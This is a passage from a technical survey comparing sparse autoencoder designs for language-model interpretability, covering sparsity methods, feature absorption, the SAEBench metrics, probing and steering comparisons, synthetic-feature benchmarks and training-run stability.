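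Nesting changes which latents are active within the L0 limit. In a related SAE with an L0 of 32 and 36,864 latents, about 22 of the 32 active latents came from the first 2,304. An L0 limit would allow the same distribution in an ordinary SAE but doesn't encourage it.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 combines nesting with JumpReLU and an L0 target, according to its announcement. This shows that nesting doesn't depend on BatchTopK, but not how much it helps JumpReLU. In their technical paper, McDougall and colleagues still list whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting as an open problem.

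### Balancing absorption against hedging

The smallest group in a Matryoshka SAE is effectively a narrow SAE, so it hedges. In the example with A and B, it can reduce its error below 1 by mixing some of B into the latent for A. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) therefore weights each group's loss separately, so that absorption from the full dictionary can offset hedging in the smaller groups.

In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the small group gave nearly perfect latents. A weight of zero caused absorption, and a very large one caused hedging. When the three specific features instead appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs that contained the general feature, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest specific feature and slight hedging of the most common one.

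One experiment on Gemma 2 2B used five groups of latents and gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. The resulting SAE did better than both standard Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on several measures, including single-latent probing, and absorption remained low. On one test of removing unwanted concepts, heavier weights on the small groups worked better, and the experimenters could not explain why.

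The same balance may explain why it helps to let the larger groups' losses train the smaller groups' latents. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post accompanying a public release of such SAEs, notes that this training pulls the general latents towards absorption. However, some of that pull can counteract hedging. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked this training, absorption fell at low L0, but probing and the language model's predictions got worse.

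Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the activation rule instead. They assign specific latents to general ones and allow a specific latent to fire only if its general latent is also active. This rules out complete absorption between assigned pairs, because the specific latent cannot fire while the general one is off. They report that Tree SAEs match or beat TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on absorption. However, the rule only requires the general latent's activation to be above zero, so even a weak activation satisfies it. In one of their SAEs, a latent for time words such as "today" also fired weakly whenever another latent fired on "Republican" or "Democrat". Because firing together does not show that one concept is a kind of the other, Cao and colleagues also check that both latents' decoder directions point towards the specific concept.

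## How the methods compare on language models

Researchers can measure feature absorption only for concepts they choose in advance, such as first letters. They use human ratings, automated scores and practical tasks to compare L1 and L0 methods more broadly. Plain L1 SAEs do worse in many of these comparisons, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from the sparsity method.

### Ratings by people

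Two studies at Google DeepMind asked people to rate latents without knowing which kind of SAE had produced them. In the earlier one, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with an L1 baseline. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, and each set was split evenly between the two designs. Raters saw the latents in random order and weren't told which layer they came from. They tried to explain each latent's behaviour, especially its strongest activations, then marked it as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable.

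If these answers are scored 2, 1 and 0, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than the L1 latents (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), equivalent to raising about one latent in eight by one grade. The p-value was 0.06, and neither model's results were significant separately. A small advantage for Gated SAEs is therefore plausible, but the study didn't establish one.

The emphasis on strong activations may also have hidden a difference. An L1 SAE has no threshold above zero, so its latents can fire weakly on unrelated text. A rater who looks mainly at the strongest examples would rarely see these weak activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues matched the ratings by model, layer, site and rater, but they don't list L0 among the matched variables.

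In the later study, from *Jumping Ahead*, raters saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and judged whether each latent was mostly monosemantic. The study covered Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at three layers and three sites of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters judged five latents from each of the 81 SAEs, for 405 ratings in total. The three designs received similar ratings. However, with 135 ratings per design, the share of "yes" answers has a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

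Neither study compares a plain L1 SAE with TopK or JumpReLU. The closest comparison is with Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty to select their latents but not to set their strengths. That evidence suggests that people find the latents about equally easy to understand whether an L1 penalty or an L0 method selects them.

### Automated scores and word patterns

*Jumping Ahead* also scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs automatically. The language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to predict the latent's activation on every word or piece of a word. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than Gated on average, but scores varied far more between latents within each design than between the two averages. The averages also combined SAEs with very different L0 values. Gemini Flash made its predictions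 on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so an explanation that fitted only those texts could still score well.

Anthropic's interpretability team ran its own evaluation in August 2024. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most designs performed about equally well, and better than the standard ReLU SAE. The reconstruction results are similar, in that a plain L1 penalty clearly performs worst and the newer designs are close together.

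Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small by explaining each latent with short word patterns. Their procedure takes texts that activate the latent, finds the shortest ending of each text that still activates it, and tests whether any word in that ending can be replaced with a wildcard. The resulting pattern might be "don't stop", or "stop" preceded by any word. The procedure builds the patterns from up to 16 random activations and tests them on another 16.

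Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted activations that occur. With the same number of latents and a similar L0, TopK had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU and slightly lower precision, at over 0.9 times the ReLU value. For example, if a ReLU SAE had a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.8, ratios of 1.5 and 0.9 would give TopK a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.72, raising the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.65.

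Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. If a ReLU latent often fires weakly on miscellaneous text, no simple pattern will predict many of its activations, which lowers its recall. The test doesn't show that the latent's direction is wrong, since a threshold might remove the weak activations without changing the direction. The test also favours latents that respond to simple word patterns over latents that respond to, say, sarcasm.

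Their probes for 61 known concepts are better evidence about directions because they use each latent's value before the activation function, where TopK has not yet discarded anything. Even without that step, TopK latents generally predicted the concepts better than ReLU latents did. This suggests that TopK learned better encoder directions in addition to removing weak activations.

### How SAEBench tests an SAE

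SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, compares seven SAE designs under nearly equal conditions: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, p-annealing and Matryoshka BatchTopK. They trained every design on a middle layer of two language models, Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) and Pythia-160M (layer 8). For each model, they used about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640 at each size, which gave 252 SAEs in total. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Training with a sparsity penalty didn't achieve the L0 targets exactly, and the actual values extended to about 1,000.

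SAEBench's eight metrics include three general measures of the kind described earlier: loss recovered, single-latent probing and automated interpretability. In the automated interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini predicts which of 14 texts, ten of them random, activate a latent. A judge that always answered "no" would get 71% right if none of the random texts activated the latent. This may be one reason the scores separate designs so poorly.

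The absorption test again uses first letters, but it also counts partial absorption. For each word, it measures how much of the letter's direction comes from the main latents for that letter and how much from other latents:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of main latents} + \text{contribution of other latents}}$$

Suppose an activation contains 10 units of the "starts with S" direction, of which the S latent supplies 4 and the "short" latent supplies 5. The absorption score is 5/9, or 0.56. If the main latents supply all 10 units, the score is zero. The published settings have no minimum size for the other latents' contributions, so any active latent that points even slightly along the letter's direction adds to the score. Some of the measured absorption may therefore be ordinary overlap between directions.

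Spurious correlation removal tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts in separate latents. In one version, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. It therefore learns to rely partly on gender. The test finds the latents most responsible for gender, typically 20 of them, sets them to zero, and runs the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

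$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on the balanced set, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If removing the gender latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74 and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 0.95, the score is 0.4. An SAE that mixes gender with profession would score low, because removing its gender latents would also remove information about profession.

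Targeted probe perturbation extends this idea to several concepts at once. For each concept $i$, such as "accountant" or "dentist", the test removes the latents most associated with it and checks the probes for every concept $j$:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

$A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the probe for concept $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after removing concept $i$'s latents. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which would give good SAEs negative scores.) If removing the accountant latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 0.25 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02 on average, the accountant concept contributes 0.23.

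RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing related facts. For example, the goal might be to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The test encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo", uses a trained mask to select which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and then lets the language model continue. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how well the other facts are preserved. A supervised method that can also learn its own directions scored 0.87, a reference for what is achievable.

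The eighth metric, unlearning, measures how well forcing selected latents to negative values removes a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while preserving its other knowledge. It is less useful for comparing the designs, because Gemma 2 2B scored high enough for a drop to be meaningful on only one of the available tests of dangerous knowledge.

### Where ReLU SAEs fall behind

The table gives the results for ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, along with the L0 range that generally suits each metric.

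| Metric | ReLU compared with other designs | L0 that tends to score best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Worst | High |
| Absorption | Worst | High |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worst | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worst | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Worst | Above 400 |
| Automated interpretability | No clear deficit | Often low |
| Single-latent probing | Best when L0 is above 200 | Moderate |
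| Unlearning | Comparable | No clear pattern |

The absorption result depends on how the ReLU SAEs were trained. In the test version of SAEBench, released in December 2024, they had less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues switched to a newer training recipe from Anthropic, the ReLU SAEs had the most. They attribute the earlier result to a large number of dead latents. That makes sense, because dead latents effectively shrink the dictionary, and smaller dictionaries have less absorption.

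The ReLU SAEs' lead in probing is hard to interpret. They achieved the best single-latent probing scores of any design, but only with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, settings few researchers use. They may have scored well because the test averages each latent's activation over a whole text. A ReLU latent's weak activations may be a nuisance to a person reading examples, but averaged over many words they could still help a classifier.

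The lead may also be too small to mean much, since the probing scores for all designs fell within a narrow range. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting values. With five latents per concept, the partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% below the fully trained ones. Small differences in probing scores are therefore weak evidence that one design has found more of the language model's real features than another.

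Karvonen and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on an untrained Pythia-1B. The latents of these SAEs scored only slightly lower on automated interpretability than those of SAEs for the trained model. The SAEs for the untrained model did much worse on probing and spurious correlation removal, so those tests depend more on what the language model has learned.

Reconstruction rankings also fail to predict the other results. When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of these gaps nearly closed, but p-annealing and ReLU remained behind. Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth on loss recovered in the low range, but they were the best on absorption, spurious correlation removal, targeted perturbation and RAVEL. P-annealing consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, even though Gated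 SAEs reconstructed better. A researcher who chose between these designs by reconstruction alone could easily pick the wrong one for isolating concepts.

### How much comes from the sparsity method

At a given width and L0, the other six designs all beat ReLU on absorption, spurious correlation removal, targeted perturbation and RAVEL, so differences in width or average L0 can't explain the whole gap. But the six include Gated SAEs, which still select latents with an L1 penalty, so an SAE can beat a plain L1 SAE on these tests without directly enforcing L0 during training. It may be enough to avoid penalizing the strengths of active latents.

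Shrinkage could lower some of the scores directly. For spurious correlation removal and targeted perturbation, SAEBench adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after removing latents. If a gender feature has strength 3 and an L1 latent represents it at 2.5, the other 0.5 is in the reconstruction error and remains after the latent is set to zero. The classifier can still use it, so the score falls even if the latent's direction is perfect. SAEBench doesn't show how much of the ReLU deficit this accounts for. Correcting the strengths of the ReLU latents before running the tests would help separate the effect of shrinkage from that of bad directions.

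Weak activations also complicate the comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that L1 SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but contribute little to reconstruction. An L1 SAE with an L0 of 100 might do nearly as well with its 30 weakest active latents switched off. If so, it should be compared with other SAEs at an L0 of 70, and some of the reported gap comes from the L1 SAE's lack of a threshold.

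Among the newer designs without nesting, the exact method seems to matter little. Karvonen and colleagues often found it hard to tell TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing apart on SAEBench. Their activation rules and penalties differ, and some control L0 much more precisely than others. Precise control of L0 makes training and fair comparison easier, but this result suggests that it doesn't by itself produce much better latents.

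Nesting makes a larger difference. Matryoshka SAEs use BatchTopK to enforce sparsity, but they beat the other designs by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. The advantage was clearest with 65,000 latents and L0 values between 40 and 200. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the rest. On Pythia-160M, they had no advantage in spurious correlation removal, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work.

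Larger dictionaries generally gave better reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for every design, but for most designs without nesting they also gave more absorption and worse spurious correlation removal. ReLU was an exception on spurious correlation removal, where its scores improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents but remained the lowest. Every SAE trained on the same amount of data, so the larger dictionaries had fewer examples per latent. Some of the apparent effect of dictionary size could therefore be undertraining, although the 16,000-latent TopK and ReLU SAEs reached most of their final scores after a tenth of the data.

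Later work has done little to settle how L1 compares with other methods when everything else is equal, partly because many comparisons no longer include it. At 16,000 latents, for example, *Shaped SAEs* compares its design only with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) includes ReLU SAEs because it re-examines all 252 SAEBench SAEs, and it reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) controls the comparison better. It tunes ReLU and Gated SAEs towards an L0 of 64 and gives them the same activations, width and training budget as its TopK SAEs. However, it compares how far features are shared and does not measure whether people can understand them.

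### Why SAEBench suggests a lower L0

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise between several uses, including human interpretation, which often benefits from a lower L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead looked for the correct L0, at which latents stop mixing features, and estimated it at 200 or slightly more for a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

No single L0 is best for all of SAEBench's metrics. Scores for targeted perturbation and RAVEL are best at an L0 above 400, while those for spurious correlation removal and probing are best at moderate values. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which is similar to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's account of feature mixing. An L0 of 100 may therefore be a good compromise, even if it causes some mixing.

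The probes also differ. SAEBench focuses on one latent per concept, while the estimate near 200 relies partly on probes with 16. A concept spread over several latents would score worse on a one-latent probe than on a 16-latent probe. SAEBench also had no L0 target between 160 and 320, so it couldn't locate a peak near 200 precisely. Dictionary size doesn't explain SAEBench's lower recommendation, because its main results come from larger dictionaries than the 32,768 latents behind the other estimate, and a larger dictionary needed a higher L0 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model.

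The SAEBench announcement suggests the compromise L0 of 50 to 150 for a large Matryoshka SAE, which had its biggest advantages at those values. An L1 SAE used only for single-latent probing would score better on the same benchmark with an L0 above 200.

### The gap to supervised probes

An SAE latent could serve as a ready-made concept detector in place of a supervised probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Their main experiments used JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, and they replicated the core results with TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B.

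One study tested whether a researcher with five ordinary probing methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes, which were k-sparse probes trained on 16 or 128 latents for each dataset. The researcher would choose the method that did best on validation data and then apply it to new data. With plenty of training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse.

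Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, since interpretable latents might steer a classifier towards sensible concepts. But SAE probes gave no consistent advantage with small training sets, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels, or test texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.64 on French test sentences because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

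Weak baselines can make SAE probes look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues' usual SAE probes, which read only the last token, beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum activation over the whole text raised the share to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. But it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole text, through a simple attention mechanism. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, but they used one dataset and a weaker whole-text baseline.

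Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to see whether newer ones were closing the gap with supervised probes. They were two versions of the L1-trained ReLU SAE and the Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka SAEs. Each design was compared at its best L0, so L1 SAEs weren't held to a sparsity level that suited another method. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation between designs. Changing from L1 to directly enforced L0 therefore doesn't come close to making SAE latents competitive with supervised probes.

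L0 itself had a clearer effect. Gemma Scope SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while dictionary size made little difference.

The gap might arise partly because the language model represents some concepts in ways that no single direction can capture. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar gap on synthetic data in which every feature has a direction, so current SAEs can fail to learn good detectors even when suitable directions exist. On that data, logistic regression reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design, Matryoshka, peaked at around 0.88.

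People can inspect the latents in SAE probes, an advantage these averages don't measure. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text whose activations seemed to conflict with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical but had been labelled grammatical. On these sentences, the latent did considerably better than ordinary logistic regression. However, once the researchers knew what to look for, they could find the same errors with the logistic regression probe.

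### Steering a model

Researchers also steer models by adding a latent's direction to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with several simpler methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept already had a latent that supposedly represented it.

One baseline, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Another prompts the language model to include the concept. AxBench measures detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, another language model gives each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so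 it is zero if any grade is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The two SAE rows show that much of the detection gap came from choosing the wrong latent. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best detector, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but this was barely above the score from counting words. The published labels also tend to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering, so a latent that recognises a concept isn't necessarily good for producing it. The linear probe is an even clearer example, with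 one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores.

All the SAEs in AxBench are JumpReLU SAEs, trained with a direct L0 penalty, and they were not competitive with prompting at steering. AxBench has no SAEs trained with L1, so it can't show whether L1 or L0 is better for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the negative result. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, SAE steering came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. This large improvement didn't require a new sparsity method, but LoRA was well behind prompting in Wu and colleagues' comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen also found evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, which contradicts earlier work.

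Interpretability scores are of limited help in choosing an SAE for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares the automated interpretability scores of many SAEs with how well they steer, and finds a rank correlation of about 0.30, which means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. At L0 values of about 160 and 320, the more interpretable SAE steered better in 62 of 105 pairs, which could easily be chance with only 15 SAEs at each level.

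## Tests with known features and agreement between training runs

When an SAE does badly on a language model, the fault could lie with the SAE or with the test, because nobody knows which features the model really has. Synthetic data removes that doubt because the researcher chooses the feature directions, builds the activations from them, and can then check every latent against the known features. A second check works without known features. The researcher trains the same SAE again from different random starting weights and sees whether it learns the same latents. L1 SAEs mostly do worse than TopK and similar methods on the first check, but often do better on the second.

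### How SynthSAEBench builds and scores its data

The toy models behind the argument about the correct L0 had 50 features at most. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are present at once. To make one activation, the generator works in four steps:

1. It draws which features are present. The base probabilities run from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and some features tend to occur together.
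2. It enforces a hierarchy of 128 trees, which covers 10,880 of the features. A feature can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be present together.
3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5, and scales a child's strength with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a fixed offset.

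Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. They used fewer latents than features because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five SAEs per design at each L0 between 15 and 45. Their λ controller brought the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs to the same L0 values as BatchTopK.

One of their scores measures directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

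$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert \cos(v_i, f_j) \rvert$$

Here $v_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $f_j$ is the direction of its paired feature, and MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient. A perfect score is 1. Random directions would score about 0.15, because with 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space, any direction lies fairly near one of them.

The other score is the latents' average F1, with each latent treated as a detector for the feature closest to its direction. A latent can have the right direction and still get a low F1 by firing on the wrong inputs.

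### L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU at the same L0

BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, had nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25 and were very close on directions and reconstruction. L1 SAEs did poorly on all three measures, including on a version of the data with a deeper hierarchy.

Shrinkage can explain some of L1's poor reconstruction, but it has no direct effect on the direction score. F1 is harder to interpret because it counts any activation above zero as firing, so the weak, spurious activations common in L1 SAEs count as much as strong ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned JumpReLU's settings to the synthetic data, while their L1 SAEs followed a published recipe apart from the controller.

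Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions and F1, despite poor reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, however, they had the lowest direction scores of four designs on the same benchmark. One score averages over pairs of latents and features and the other over true features, which may explain some of the conflict. The conflict is still a reason not to rely on one ranking.

The best Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes, but some of this gap comes from the scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the cut-off that maximised F1 for each probe but did not do the same for the latents. They also tested the probes on the 4,096 most common features, which are not necessarily the ones the latents matched. Changing L0 did not close the gap, because raising it improved recall but lowered precision.

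L1 did much better when each feature's strength varied more between inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso held L0 at 25 and raised the standard deviation of that strength to as much as 10, about twice the average strength. Every design's directions improved, and L1's became the best, but F1 and explained variance fell for every design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that strong activations make a feature's direction easier to find, while weak ones are hard to tell from interference.

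Some of the fall in F1 may be an artefact of the generator, which replaces negative strengths with zero. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the features counted as present would have zero strength, so no latent could detect them. The true L0 would also drop from 34 to about 23 or lower, and an SAE with an L0 of 25 would no longer have too few active latents. That might be one reason the directions improved, though it doesn't explain why they improved most with L1.

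### Matching Pursuit and the limits of reconstruction

A Matching Pursuit SAE also enforces L0 directly, but it selects its latents one after another and has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose decoder direction best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder until it has made k selections.

Matching Pursuit avoids a weakness of the usual encoder, which computes every latent's activation from the original input. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A simple encoder that uses these directions without a bias gives activations of 1 and 0.8. If both latents are active, the reconstruction is (1.64, 0.48), with a squared error of 0.64. Matching Pursuit first selects the first latent with an activation of 1, which reconstructs the input exactly, so the second latent stays inactive.

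On *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and no dead latents, but its directions and F1 were poor. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Reconstruction then got worse for the other designs but better for Matching Pursuit, even as its directions and F1 got worse.

They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap between feature directions. After it subtracts the features it can identify, there is always a remainder, and with many latents in few dimensions, one of them will point roughly in the remainder's direction whether or not its feature is present. With 4,096 random directions, the best match for an arbitrary remainder removes roughly 5% of its squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Those small gains add up over 25 choices. Matching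 Pursuit is the clearest case so far of an SAE that controls L0 and reconstructs very well without learning the right latents.

### Smaller comparisons of L1 and TopK

Bal's comparison is much smaller, with eight dimensions. TopK recovered all 22 well-represented features at an L0 of about 4, and L1 recovered 77% of them. Reconstruction error was again a poor guide to feature recovery. At the higher L0 values where both methods found only 23% of the features, TopK's error was less than a fifth of L1's.

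Bal also tested whether the matched latents fire by presenting each feature on its own to a TopK SAE with k = 4. Two of the 22 matched latents didn't activate for their features, even though their directions were almost perfect. The toy network stores some features as pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each such pair. Absolute cosine similarity matches that latent to both features, but a latent's activation can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. Counting only the features that activate their matched latent gives 20 out of 22. Bal didn't run this test on L1 SAEs, so their 77% could be too high as well.

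Bal's results at higher L0 may not be very repeatable. Over three training runs, TopK SAEs with k = 13 recovered 11% of the features on average. When he retrained that configuration with settings meant to make the computation exactly reproducible, the SAE recovered 18 of the 22 features (82%). The k = 4 SAE again recovered all 22. The comparison at an L0 of about 4 therefore looks more reliable than the others, but it covers only one toy network.

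Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found a larger gap on data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features present at a time. TopK had a direction score of 0.97 and L1 had 0.63. They set k to the true number of features present at a time, which nobody could do for a language model. They also drew the feature strengths from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half were negative, and an ordinary ReLU latent can't represent a negative strength. Their theoretical analysis describes a TopK encoder that keeps the sign. If the experiment used that encoder, part of the gap comes from how the methods handle negative strengths rather than from sparsity.

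Karvonen, Wright and colleagues introduced p-annealing on chess and Othello models, an earlier compromise between synthetic data and language models. They tested whether latents detected facts about the board, such as a knight on a particular square, and p-annealing did better than plain L1. Researchers know the board position but not how the network represents it, so a latent that detects no single fact about the board could still be correct.

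### What synthetic data assumes

*SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is one fixed direction and that an activation is the sum of the features present, plus an offset. Language models may be more complicated, since some seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the overall size of the activations to those in a layer of Pythia-160M, but they had no measurements on which to base the number of features or the strength of their correlations. They also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model.

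Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the benchmark is a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold exactly has little hope on a language model. This argument is convincing for SAEs in general but less so for ranking designs, because the rankings depend on settings that nobody can check. Making feature strengths more variable was enough to move L1 from poor directions to the best ones. The benchmark does reproduce several patterns from language models, including the strong performance of Matryoshka SAEs and the trade-off between precision and recall. This supports the general approach but doesn't show which level of variability is realistic.

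### Whether a second run learns the same latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

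Two training runs of a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

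Paulo and Belrose report that on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents between training runs than TopK SAEs did, and that this held when they controlled for sparsity. Gated SAEs don't penalise the final strengths of their latents, so shrinkage probably doesn't explain why L1 SAEs are more consistent.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured agreement between training runs in more detail, using SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if a similar decoder direction appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%.

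| Design | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| L1 | 91 | 76.4% | 0.6% | 0.856 |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 0.862 |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 0.892 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 0.876 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |

The trade-off between stability and reconstruction that Gerasimov and colleagues describe can't fully explain the differences in stability. The L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 reconstructs about as well as the TopK SAE with k = 32 but is clearly more stable. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK at a similar L0, so penalising the number of active latents doesn't necessarily reduce stability as much as fixing that number does.

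Duplicate latents could inflate the L1 figures, because this test lets several latents match the same latent in another run and an L1 penalty doesn't discourage latents from sharing a direction. Paulo and Belrose allowed each latent only one match and still found L1 more consistent, so duplicates are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

A more likely explanation is that the L1 penalty favors some dictionaries over others that reconstruct the input equally well, whereas TopK with too large a k does not. This would also fit both teams' finding that TopK SAEs agreed less as k increased.

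### The study that favours TopK

Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on Pythia-160M. They used the same kind of direction score as in their synthetic test, but compared two trained SAEs. TopK and BatchTopK agreed most across training runs, with an average similarity of about 0.80.

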